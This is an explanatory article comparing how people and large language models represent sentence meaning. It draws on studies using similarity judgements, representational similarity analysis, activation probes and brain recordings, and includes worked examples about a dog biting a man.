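# Do people and language models that agree about what a text means represent it in the same way?

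## What does it mean for a person and a model to read a text in the same way?

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on these models, and every day people ask them whether two sentences mean the same thing, whether one statement follows from another, or what a clause in a contract rules out. Answers to such questions about meaning are semantic judgements, and people and models often make the same ones. For example, both will say that "The dog bit the man" and "The man was bitten by the dog" describe the same event.

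That agreement concerns outputs. When a person says yes, something in the brain represents a biting, with the dog as the biter and the man as the one bitten. The model says yes after a long series of arithmetical operations. The answer alone doesn't show whether the two processes have anything in common. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that psychologists faced the same difficulty before they had tools for observing the brain, and had to infer how the mind works from answers, errors and reaction times. Researchers who study a language model can inspect every internal number, at least if its developer publishes it, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they mean. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the difficulty of interpreting them to training, which tunes billions of parameters automatically and makes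 it hard to tell what any single parameter is for or how the whole procedure works.

### Five sentences about a dog and a man

A small set of sentences makes the question concrete.

| Sentence | How it relates to the original | Correct judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The dog bit the man. | The original | |
| The man was bitten by the dog. | Passive paraphrase | Same event |
| Der Hund biss den Mann. | German translation | Same event |
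| The dog did not bite the man. | Negation | Contradicts the original |
| The man bit the dog. | Roles swapped | A different event |

A competent reader has to pass two tests on this set. The first is invariance, which means treating texts with the same meaning alike, so the passive and the German sentence should lead to the same answers as the original. The second is sensitivity, which means treating texts with different meanings differently, so the negation and the swap should lead to different answers. Either test is easy to pass if a system ignores the other. A program that only lists content words (dog, bite, man) would correctly class the original and the passive as identical, but would wrongly class the original and the swap as identical too. A program that compares spelling letter by letter would separate all five sentences, including the passive and the German sentence, which mean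 the same as the original.

Surface resemblance is a poor guide to whether two sentences mean the same thing. The swap contains the same five words as the original, while the German sentence shares none of them. The passive and the swap both put "man" first and "dog" last, but the man is bitten in the passive and does the biting in the swap. *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production* gives a similar example, with a surfer who sees, or is seen by, a violinist. In German, the articles mark the roles, so the word order can change. "Den Mann biss der Hund" puts the man first, but the dog still bites him.

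Frankland and Greene (2015), in *An architecture for encoding sentence meaning in left mid-superior temporal cortex*, scanned people as they read sentences made of the same parts, such as one where a dog chases a man and one where the man chases the dog. They found a region on the left side of the brain whose activity differs between such sentences, so the difference appears in people's brain activity as well as in their answers.

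A reader could get the paraphrase right without using the grammar, just by knowing that dogs bite people far more often than people bite dogs. People sometimes misread a description of an unlikely event as describing a likely one, and *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports a similar bias in ChatGPT-3.5. Careful experiments therefore use reversible sentences, in which either participant could plausibly have performed the action. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), Denning, Guo and colleagues give the example of a painter pushing a chef, where readers have to use the grammar to tell who pushed whom because knowing about painters and chefs doesn't help.

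### What happens inside a language model

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which recalculates every list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Within the layers, components called attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head calculates weights for the tokens available to it and uses them to blend those tokens' lists into the token's new list, so the activation at "bit" can carry information about "dog". After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token. To write an answer, the system picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

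Most current models process text strictly from left to right. At "bit", such a model has not yet processed "the man", so no activation at that point can represent the whole event. Denning and colleagues wanted one list of numbers per sentence, so for the left-to-right models they used the list at the full stop.

Even a short sentence produces a lot of numbers. The smaller version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. If the five words and the full stop count as one token each, "The dog bit the man." produces 192 activations, or nearly 800,000 numbers, and none of them is labelled "dog" or "biter". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to put such numbers into words, using one model to turn an activation into text and another to turn the text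 back into an activation.

### Representation, content and format

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a "representation". In that sense a model represents everything it processes, so calling an activation a representation adds no information. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* uses a stricter sense from the philosophy of cognitive science, in which a representation has to help explain what a system does.

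Harding's account begins by dividing a model in two at some layer. The part below turns a sentence into an activation, and the part above turns the activation into an answer. Now take some property of the sentence, for instance which participant does the biting. On this account the activations represent that property if they meet three criteria:

- they carry information about who bit whom;
- the upper part of the model uses that information to perform its task;
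- an activation could, at least in principle, get the biter wrong.

To apply the criterion of use, a researcher removes the information about the biter from the activation, leaves the rest unchanged, and checks whether the model's answers get worse. If they stay the same, the activation contained the information, but the model did not use it to answer.

Philosophers disagree about the last criterion. Harding supports it because representations should explain failures as well as successes. In Harding's invented example, a model rejects the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has classed "waltzes" as a verb. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. We can compare people and models without settling this disagreement, because the comparison depends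 on information and how it is used. For this purpose, a representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that the system uses when it acts or answers.

Two representations can have the same content but different formats. Content is what a representation is about, and format is how it encodes that content. *Marr's computational level and delineating phenomena* uses the example of thirteen, which is "13" in decimal notation and "1101" in binary. The number is the same in both, but the digits and the rules for working with them are different.

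Format also depends on what a system does with its states. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, distinguishes all the ways a medium can vary from the variation that affects the system's operations. Handwritten numerals can vary in ink colour, for example, but colour is not part of the format if no step of the arithmetic depends on it. Mallory also argues that a single language model contains several formats at once. Some content is encoded in directions in activation space, and some in the distances between activations. Attention heads calculate these distances, which makes them available to the rest of the model. The brain appears to use several formats as well, so there may be no single format of meaning in either people or models.

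In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) argues that human language relies on "supralinear" formats, roughly structures richer than a row of items, such as a branching tree, and that the design of current language models supports linear formats at best. He concludes that these models are models of the text they learned from, and that we can learn little about human capacities from them. If he is right about the formats, a person and a model could agree on every line of the table above and still encode what they agree on in quite different forms.

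### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that to understand an information-processing system, we should describe it at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses to solve that problem, and the implementation level is how its physical parts carry out those steps. Ku and colleagues, who apply these levels to language models, explain them using birds. Every flying bird has to solve the same aerodynamic problem, but species solve it with different patterns of flapping and soaring, which their muscles and feathers carry out.

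Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* presented an earlier, four-level version of the scheme and described the levels as nearly independent. This matters for reading because matching answers are evidence about the computational level but leave questions of content and format, which belong to the algorithmic level, largely open. Nobody who thinks that people and models understand a text alike denies that they differ in implementation, since people have neurons and models run on chips.

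Even at the computational level, a test provides evidence only about the questions it includes. Language models are trained to predict the next token, and this can affect their answers to questions the tester didn't ask. Ku and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in written text. A tester who had used only lists of 30 letters would have concluded that the model could count.

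The claim that people and models read alike is interesting mainly as a claim about the algorithmic level. Kelly even claims, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, that the algorithm determines what kind of system something is. There may, however, be nothing to compare at this level. Harding allows that it may be a mistake to say that models represent linguistic properties, and that the only true explanations may describe either inputs and outputs or the movement of points in a high-dimensional space. She finds it more convincing, though, that current models do have such representations.

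### Four grades of sameness

Reading a text "in the same way" can mean four things, each a stronger claim than the last about what happens inside the two readers.

1. The same answers. Person and model give the same semantic judgements: yes to the passive, no to the swap.
2. The same pattern of similarities. Both find the same pairs of texts alike, so that for each of them the passive lies closer to the original than the swap does. Researchers test this by comparing people's ratings, or their brain activity, with the distances between a model's activations, a method known as representational similarity analysis.
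3. The same information. An observer could recover the same facts, such as who did the biting, from the internal states of each. The usual tool for models is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read the fact off the activations.
4. The same causal role. The information does the same work in both. Change the model's internal state so that the man is the biter, leave the rest alone, and its answers should shift as a person's would who had misheard the sentence.

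A system can reach a later grade without reaching an earlier one. Two adding machines, one decimal and one binary, hold the same numbers and use them in the same way. But in binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, which differ in every place, while 3 is 0011, which differs from 7 in only one. If we compare numbers by their shared digits, 7 is more like 3 than like 8 in the binary machine. This pattern of similarities reflects the machine's format, not a difference in content.

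Something like this may happen in language models. Denning and colleagues took 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and wrote a passive paraphrase and a role-swapped version of each. In all four models they examined, the original's activation was closer to the swap's than to the paraphrase's. About 120 people rated the similarity of such pairs from 1 to 100, and they rated the paraphrase as closer to the original than the swap. A further experiment tested whether classifiers could identify who did what in harder sentences ("It was the milk that the man gave the woman"). Classifiers using the activations mostly scored below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier using the weights of one attention head in BERT, the oldest and smallest of the four models, reached 79%. BERT therefore contained the information, but in a place that hardly affected the overall comparison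 of activations. The experiment did not test whether BERT's predictions depend on that head.

This result may not generalize to other models. The largest of the four tested had 8 billion parameters, and none had the further training on human feedback that chat systems receive, which Denning and colleagues say might change the result. They also acknowledge that their comparison was uneven, because it set what people said against what the models represented internally. *Event knowledge in large language models* reports results more favourable to the models. The models it examined gave highly correlated scores to the active and passive versions of a sentence, and a probe trained on both voices separated plausible from implausible events as well as one trained on a single voice. The materials may explain part of the difference, since this probe was detecting differences in plausibility, and Denning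 and colleagues had chosen sentences without such differences.

Much everyday talk about what language models understand moves from the first grade to the last without stopping at the two between. Written out, the inference is short:

*Premise.* People and language models give the same semantic judgements about a wide range of texts.

*Conclusion.* The internal states behind those judgements therefore represent the meaning of the texts in the same way.

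The claim that a person and a model represent a text in the same way could mean that their internal states have the same content and that they use it in the same way. A stronger version adds that the states have the same format. Whether the person and the model agree about what the text means can be measured, but it is a separate question whether either version of the claim follows from their agreement.

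## How closely do human and model judgements of meaning agree?

Agreement is easy to score for the five sentences about the dog and the man, because every competent reader gives the same answers. But people differ on many judgements of meaning, such as whether it is possible to stay awake for five days or whether a seal is graceful. A model can't agree with everyone in these cases, so any measure of how well it agrees with people has to account for how well people agree with one another.

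### Ratings, choices and the noise ceiling

In a rating task, such as the one Denning and colleagues used, participants see two words or sentences and rate their similarity as a number. Ratings show how large a difference seems to people, but people use scales differently, and one person's 60 may mean the same as another's 80. Choice tasks avoid this problem because they don't use a scale. In a triplet task, participants see an anchor word and two others, and choose which is closer in meaning to the anchor. In an odd-one-out task, they see three items and pick the one that fits least, which implies that the other two are the most similar pair. Each choice shows only which pair is closer and not by how much, so researchers need many of them.

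Researchers usually score choices by how often the model and the people agree. Random guessing gives about 50% agreement in a triplet task and 33% in an odd-one-out task. For ratings, they use a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of values rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one rises exactly as the other falls. The most common kind, Pearson's, measures how close the values come to lying on a straight line. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values. If a person rates three pairs at 10, 20 and 90 and a model gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the rank correlation is 1 because the order is the same, while Pearson's correlation is about 0.74.

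A score of 0.7 may be poor or excellent, depending on the noise ceiling, which is the highest agreement a model could reach given how much people agree with one another. If people split 60 to 40 on a triplet, at least 40% of them will disagree with whichever answer a model gives. For correlations, researchers usually estimate the ceiling as a range, and *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, a study of vision, describes the usual method. The lower bound is the average correlation between each participant's data and the mean of all the other participants' data. The upper bound uses the mean of everyone's data, which raises the correlation a little because each participant's data are included in the mean. A model that scores within this range does as well as any model could on those data.

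The ceiling depends on how researchers calculate it. Averaging over many people cancels out individual quirks, so the averages of two groups can agree almost perfectly even if the people in them differ a good deal.

### Representational similarity analysis on four sentences

Ratings and activations are hard to compare directly. A person gives one number for a pair of sentences, while a model computes thousands for each token, and those numbers have no individual counterparts in the person's rating. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids this problem by comparing relations between items. Neuroscientists developed it for brain recordings, but it works on anything that yields a dissimilarity for each pair of items. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) lists people's judgements and the layers of a neural network among the possible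 sources.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps. The researcher calculates how dissimilar every pair of items is within each system, measures how well the two sets of dissimilarities agree, and tests statistically whether the result is likely to hold for other people and other items.

Four of the sentences from the previous section are enough to show the first two steps:

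- A: The dog bit the man.
- B: The man was bitten by the dog.
- C: The dog did not bite the man.
- D: The man bit the dog.

Four sentences make six pairs. For a person, the dissimilarity of each pair could come from ratings. For a model, a common choice is one minus the cosine similarity of the two sentences' activations. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The values below are invented, and they assume a model whose activations mostly track which words the sentences share. Rank 1 is the most similar pair.

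| Pair | Person | Rank | Model | Rank | Difference in rank | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.05 | 1 | 0.20 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| A–C | 0.80 | 4 | 0.15 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A–D | 0.70 | 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B–C | 0.85 | 5 | 0.30 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| B–D | 0.75 | 3 | 0.25 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| C–D | 0.90 | 6 | 0.18 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 28. Spearman's rank correlation for n pairs without ties is

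ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

which here gives 1 − (6 × 28) / (6 × 35) = 1 − 168/210 = 0.2.

The person's ordering of the pairs agrees only weakly with the model's. For the person, the original and its paraphrase are nearly identical and every other pair is far apart. In the model, the closest pair is the original and the swap, which contain the same five words. Two pairs, A–B and C–D, account for 18 of the 28 points.

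Nili and colleagues recommend rank correlations because brain scanners may distort the size of the dissimilarities, in which case only their order is trustworthy. But ranks ignore the size of the gaps. In the person's column, the jump from 0.05 to 0.70 matters most because it separates sameness of meaning from difference, but in ranks it counts the same as the step from 0.70 to 0.75. Another model could also put A–B at 0.05 but have the other five pairs in reverse order, from C–D at 0.70 up to A–D at 0.90. This model would separate the paraphrase from everything else just as the person does, yet its rank correlation with the person would be −0.14, lower than that of the model that tracks shared words. With Pearson's correlation, the new model would score higher, at 0.90 compared with 0.05 for the model that tracks shared words.

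Studies use many more than six pairs, which makes their results less erratic. For example, 240 sentences give 28,680 pairs. But nearly all of those pairs combine sentences about unrelated things, so a model can score highly by separating the topics, even if it can't tell any original from its swap. An RSA score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles negation or word order, unless the researcher chose sentences that test them.

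### When answers and activations diverge

A model's judgements of meaning can be measured from what it writes or from its activations. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared both with human choices. It used an existing set of word triplets for which 1,322 people had chosen which of two words was closer in meaning to an anchor word. At least 17 people had judged each triplet, and 2,539 triplets had a majority answer after ties were excluded.

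Linhardt and colleagues tested 32 openly available models, from 270 million to 9 billion parameters. They entered the three words into each model one at a time, recorded the activations at every layer, and checked which of the other two words had activations with the higher cosine similarity to the anchor's. Fifteen of the models had been instruction-tuned, meaning further trained to follow requests. The researchers also asked these models the question in a written prompt and told them to answer with only one word.

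Individual people agreed with the majority 82% of the time. The activations of the instruction-tuned models agreed with it between 77% and 82% of the time at the best layer, and model size made no consistent difference. Scores for the models' written answers varied much more. In the smallest Qwen-2.5 model, which has half a billion parameters, the activations agreed with the majority on 80% of triplets but the answers agreed on only 44%, which is worse than guessing. Formatting errors don't explain the low score, because only 4% of the model's answers broke the rules. Four models from Apple's OpenELM family hardly ever gave a valid answer, yet their activations scored between 77% and 81%. The two measures matched closely only in the largest models, such as Google's Gemma2-9B, which scored 82% by its activations and 83% by its answers.

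In the terms of the previous section, the small models have roughly the human pattern of similarities but don't give the human answers. However, the researchers calculated the cosine similarities themselves. If a small model's answers don't depend on those similarities, the similarities fail Harding's criterion of use, at least for this task.

Many of the triplets behind the activation scores are easy, such as judging whether "fruit" is closer to "pear" or to "merchandise". A simple method that uses no language model, only how strongly people associate each word with the senses and with bodily actions, gets 74%, which is most of the way from guessing to human performance. Linhardt and colleagues also chose each model's best layer using the same triplets on which they reported its score, which slightly favours the models.

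The disagreements are perhaps more informative than the averages. For the anchor "cat", most people chose "meow", but in every model without instruction tuning, "rat" was closer at the best layer. People matched "dryer" with "lint", while these models matched it with "dishwasher". Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes match words by association where the models match them by type, though they warn that a few selected examples can't establish this. The instructions didn't specify which kind of similarity to judge, so neither kind of answer is wrong.

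Activations can also be more reliable than outputs for judging whether an event could happen. A model's outputs include the probability it assigns to a sentence, as well as its written answers. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues found conditions under which every model they tested did worse than chance at giving unlikely sentences a higher probability than impossible ones, such as one in which a brake gives a car a parking ticket. The probability of a sentence partly reflects which words tend to occur together, as "brake" and "car" do.

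Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the same distinction in the models' activations. They used sentences in four categories: probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable. Examples of the four, in order, are cooling a drink with ice, with snow, with fire and with yesterday. For two given categories, they took many pairs of sentences that differ only in category, subtracted one sentence's activation at the full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences. Averaging should largely cancel out details such as drinks and ice, leaving a direction in activation space that runs from, say, improbable to impossible. They then classified a new pair by checking which sentence's activation lay further along that direction.

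They also tested the directions on sentences from other studies. Some of these were impossible or inconceivable for different reasons than the sentences used to find the directions, such as breaking laws of biology rather than physics. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions classified the new pairs at least as well as sentence probabilities did. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports roughly 85% accuracy even for the closest categories, such as improbable and impossible. Guessing would give 50%, since the task is to tell which sentence in a pair belongs to which category. The directions also separated "The teacher bought the laptop" from "The laptop bought the teacher". A list of words could not do this because both sentences contain the same words, but a reader can tell them apart by plausibility alone.

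Unlike the word-triplet study, this one included a preliminary intervention, in which Lepori and colleagues added the directions to the activations of two small models while the models completed sentences. Without the intervention, one model completed "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk". Pushing it towards the impossible produced "video game" and "snake", and pushing it towards the inconceivable produced "smile". The effect was unreliable. When the other model completed a sentence about hitting a ball, the push towards the inconceivable produced "hammer" and "bat". But on average the models' output changed as predicted, which is some evidence that the models use this information.

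### Similar ratings with different patterns

In both of these studies, a model's activations agreed with people more than its outputs did. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite, with strong surface agreement but weaker agreement at a deeper level.

The materials were 240 short sentences in six categories: conventional, idiomatic, emotional, funny, sarcastic and Gen Z slang. Half were sensible examples of their category, and half were altered versions that had lost the relevant quality, such as "eat the bullet" for "bite the bullet". The participants, 211 undergraduates, each rated about 32 sentences by answering 40 questions per sentence on a scale from 1 to 10, such as whether it was sarcastic, sentimental or concerning. About 28 people rated each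 sentence. Four models answered the same questions for all 240 sentences, once with the participants' instructions and once with a stricter prompt that also asked for a one-sentence justification.

Bollepally and colleagues then compared people and models in two ways. For surface similarity, they averaged the ratings within each category and correlated the 40 averages. For RSA, they treated the 40 ratings of each sentence as a point in space, calculated the distance between each pair of sentences, and correlated the distances.

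| Model | Surface, first prompt | Surface, second prompt | RSA, first prompt | RSA, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

For three of the four models, agreement is lower under RSA whichever prompt is used. Agreement is generally highest for conventional and emotional sentences and lowest for idioms, jokes and slang. Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar outputs can come from differently organised representations.

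That conclusion goes further than the data, because the study compared only outputs and did not examine the models' activations. Its "representations" are patterns in the ratings, so the result shows that the models agree with people about what idioms are like on average and agree less about which idioms resemble each other. This is a real difference in semantic judgement. It may have a cause in the models' internal states, but the study did not test whether it does.

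Part of the gap may also come from how the two measures are calculated. If a model rates "break a leg" as too sarcastic and "a piece of cake" as not sarcastic enough, the two errors cancel in the category average but not in the distances between sentences. Any imperfect rater, human or model, is therefore likely to show some drop from the first measure to the second.

Bollepally and colleagues split the participants at random into two groups and ran the same analyses on them to see how large a drop to expect. The two groups agreed better with each other than the models did with people, though the paper gives their agreement under RSA as 0.95 to 1.00 in one place and 0.75 to 0.85 in another. Noise in the human ratings therefore can't be the whole explanation. But each group's ratings are an average over about 14 people, while a model contributes a single set of ratings. Comparing one person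 with the group would be more relevant, and one person would probably agree with the group less well than an average of 14 people does.

Llama's results are a further reason for caution. Its RSA score fell from 0.49 to 0.19 when the prompt asked for a one-sentence justification, while its surface score hardly moved. If the RSA score measured a stable organisation of meaning inside the model, this change to the prompt shouldn't have lowered it so much.

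The study also compared three generations of Google's Gemma, with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, and found no consistent benefit from size. Under RSA, agreement on slang rose from 0.43 in Gemma 3 to 0.69 in Gemma 4, while agreement on emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31 across the series. The models also differ in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

Gemma-4-31B is the newest model in any of these studies, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Studies of activations need openly available models, and researchers often choose small ones because they are cheaper to run. In the word-triplet study, larger models gave written answers closer to people's, so the much larger systems now in use may well give the majority answer to most triplets. It is harder to guess whether their activations are any more human-like, because size made little difference to how human-like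 the activations were in that study.

### Do models reflect human disagreement?

So far, the human side of each comparison has been a majority or an average. A model could match the majority on every item and still fail to reflect people's knowledge of which items are debatable. For example, almost everyone agrees that "lollipop" is closer to "lollypop" than to "officer", while other triplets of words divide people nearly evenly.

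Linhardt and colleagues tested for this by checking whether a model's two distances from the anchor were nearly equal on the triplets where people were divided. They tended to be, but the correlation between human agreement and how clearly the activations favoured one word stayed below 0.4 in every model and was no higher in larger ones.

The results for possible and impossible events are more favourable. Lepori and colleagues measured how far each sentence lay along three of their directions and used the three numbers to predict how people's answers would divide. For one set of sentences, people judged whether something could happen. The table compares a few of the predictions from Gemma-2-9B with the share of people who answered "possible".

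| Someone is about to... | People | Predicted from directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

The directions follow people's growing doubt as hours become days and then years, while the sentence probabilities barely change. Brown University quotes Lepori as saying that where people divided evenly between "impossible" and "improbable", the models also assigned roughly 50%. These percentages come from a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula fitted to the human answers, rather than directly from the language model. Lepori and colleagues left out each sentence in turn and predicted it from the rest. The activations order the sentences from more to less possible, and the human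 answers determine where along that order the formula places the split in opinion.

The two studies may disagree because Linhardt and colleagues used raw distances, which mix together every way two words can differ, while Lepori and colleagues first isolated the relevant differences and then adjusted the scale to human data. A model's activations can contain information about how debatable an item is even if the overall distances between them don't show it, as with BERT's information about who did what to whom.

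### How far do people agree with one another?

The 82% agreement with the majority on word triplets implies that two people picked at random gave the same answer at least about 70% of the time. That is well above chance, but many of those triplets had one obviously unrelated option. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used harder comparisons and tested whether people differ because they answer carelessly or because they have different concepts.

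The participants were 1,799 people in the United States. Half made judgements about ten animals, including finches, penguins, seals and whales, and half about ten American politicians. Each participant had one of the ten as a target and saw the other nine in 36 different pairs. For each pair, they chose which was more similar to the target, for example whether a finch is more similar to a whale or to a penguin. Every pair appeared twice, and participants gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't answering at random. Both answers came from the same session, so this doesn't show that people would answer the same way a month later.

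Agreement between different people was much lower. Marti and colleagues put it at 50% on average, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the concept, and take this to mean that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. The figures are hard to interpret because 33% can't be the simple percentage of matching answers. On a question with two possible answers, random pairs agree about half the time when opinion is evenly split, and more often when it isn't.

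Their main analysis doesn't depend on this figure. It sorts people into groups whose members answer alike, and adds a new group only if the data justify it. It allows for slips at the rate observed when people answered the same question twice, so ordinary carelessness shouldn't create extra groups. This produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Marti and colleagues then used a technique from ecology for estimating the number of unseen species, and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants in the population. The probability that two random people belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for the animals and 13% to 33% for the politicians.

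People seem largely unaware of how many others share their answers. When participants guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer, they guessed about two thirds for most questions, including questions on which almost nobody else had given the same answer.

People with the same concepts can still make different similarity judgements. One person may compare a penguin with a whale because both swim, and another may compare it with a chicken because both are birds, though both people know all of these facts. They would differ in which respect they found relevant, as with the cat, the rat and the meow. A second experiment partly answers this objection. Another 1,000 people answered yes or no to 105 questions about the features of each animal or politician, such as whether a finch is smart. The number of groups was similar, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians.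 But as Marti and colleagues acknowledge, people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may have different ideas of seals or different ideas of grace.

Inferring shared representations from shared judgements is also uncertain, for two people as well as for a person and a model. *Avoiding Conflict* notes, citing earlier work, that two people can give matching answers on similarity tasks without having identical concepts.

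### Which human reading should a model match?

If people's concepts vary this much, the majority answers may not reflect any one person's reading. Suppose three people answer three questions. The first says yes, yes, no; the second yes, no, yes; and the third no, yes, yes. The majority answer to each question is yes, but nobody answered yes to all three. Measured against the majority, a model that answered yes to all three would score 100%, while a model that gave exactly the first person's answers would score 67%.

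The same problem affects RSA when researchers average the human dissimilarities before comparing them with a model's. If some people group penguins with chickens and others group them with whales, the average places penguins somewhere between the two, and a model that groups them either way scores lower. A low score against the average could therefore mean that the model resembles a minority of people or that it resembles no one. Comparing the model with each person separately, or with each group that answers alike, would show which is true.

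Lepori and colleagues predicted something different again, the spread of people's answers. When 53% of people say that someone could stay awake for five days, no individual need be 53% sure, and many may be quite certain one way or the other. Activations that predict this split carry information about a population of readers. That would make sense for a system trained on text by very many people, but it isn't the same as having one reader's view.

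Disagreement among readers matters more for some questions than for others. In the experiment on features, nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, and most of the disagreement was about qualities such as gracefulness. Two people may also differ over whether dogs are more like wolves or cats and still agree about who bit whom in a sentence. For paraphrases, role swaps and plain negations, competent readers usually share one answer, so it makes sense to ask whether a model gives it. For the similarity of words, the tone of a joke or what counts as possible, a single agreement score compares the model with a mixture of readers, and it should be reported with a measure of how much those readers differed.

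## What do comparisons between brains and models show?

Brain recordings allow a more direct comparison of internal states than ratings and choices, which are answers even when researchers compare them with a model's activations. When a person reads "The dog bit the man," their brain responds to the words even if they don't answer any question about the sentence.

The main studies use two kinds of brain recording. Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. It covers the whole brain, but blood flow takes seconds to respond to neural activity. Electrocorticography uses electrodes that surgeons place on the surface of the brain, usually to find the source of epileptic seizures. It tracks activity over fractions of a second, but only where the patient's treatment required electrodes.

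### How an encoding model works

Many comparisons use an encoding model, a formula that predicts brain activity from a language model's activations. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. They record people's brain activity while the people read or listen to a text.
2. They enter the same text into the language model and save its activations at one layer.
3. Using part of the text, they find the weights that best convert the activations into the signal from one electrode or voxel.
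4. They use those weights to predict the signal for the rest of the text, and measure how well the predictions match the recording.

For each word, the formula is

predicted signal = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the x's are the numbers in the word's activation, and b and the w's are the fitted weights. This is a linear map (strictly, one with a constant added), so the effect of each number doesn't depend on the others. An activation can contain thousands of numbers while a recording covers only a few thousand words, which makes it easy to find weights that fit by chance. Researchers therefore shorten the activations first or use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Testing on held-out text shows whether the weights work beyond the data used to fit them.

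Held-out text is a good test only if it is independent of the training text. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) reanalysed brain responses to short passages that earlier studies had split at random into training and test sentences. A test sentence could therefore come from the same passage as training sentences, and brain activity tends to be similar at nearby moments whatever the sentences mean. A model with no linguistic information, which represented only how close together items were within a passage, scored extremely well on the random split. Layers of GPT2-XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, that did well on the random split tended to do badly when the test used unbroken stretches of text. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

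### What a good fit establishes

When an encoding model predicts brain activity well on properly held-out text, the language model's activations contain information that the brain activity also reflects, and a linear map can recover it. The brain and the language model may still represent that information in different formats. Suppose the activity of a brain region rises in proportion to a number, and a machine stores the same number in binary. An encoding model with the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 would convert 1101 into 8 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 13 and predict the region's activity perfectly, although nothing in the region corresponds to a binary digit.

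A good fit is also weak evidence that a model and a brain process text in the same way, since two systems can reach the same information by different steps. The regression only predicts brain activity from the model's activations, not the reverse. It can give a weight of zero to anything in the activations that the brain activity doesn't reflect, so a model can contain a great deal of information that people don't use without lowering its score.

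The shared information may also be shallow. *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025) cites studies in which even untrained language models predicted brain activity well. It also cites an analysis in which most of what language models could explain came from the rate at which words appeared and from static word embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context.

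### Deeper layers match later brain responses

The order in which a model's layers match brain activity provides more evidence about procedure than a single score does. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) studied nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. Seven of them had electrodes in the four regions of interest.

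The researchers took activations from all 48 layers of GPT2-XL and reduced each layer's activations to 50 numbers. They fitted a separate encoding model for every combination of electrode, layer and time, using 161 time points from two seconds before each word began to two seconds after. The 93 electrodes in the four regions required more than 700,000 of these models. For each layer, the researchers found when its predictions were best and correlated that time with the layer's position in GPT2-XL. The table gives the results for words that GPT2-XL predicted correctly.

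| Region | Electrodes | Correlation between layer and time of best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus, near the early auditory cortex | 28 | −0.24 (not significant) |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

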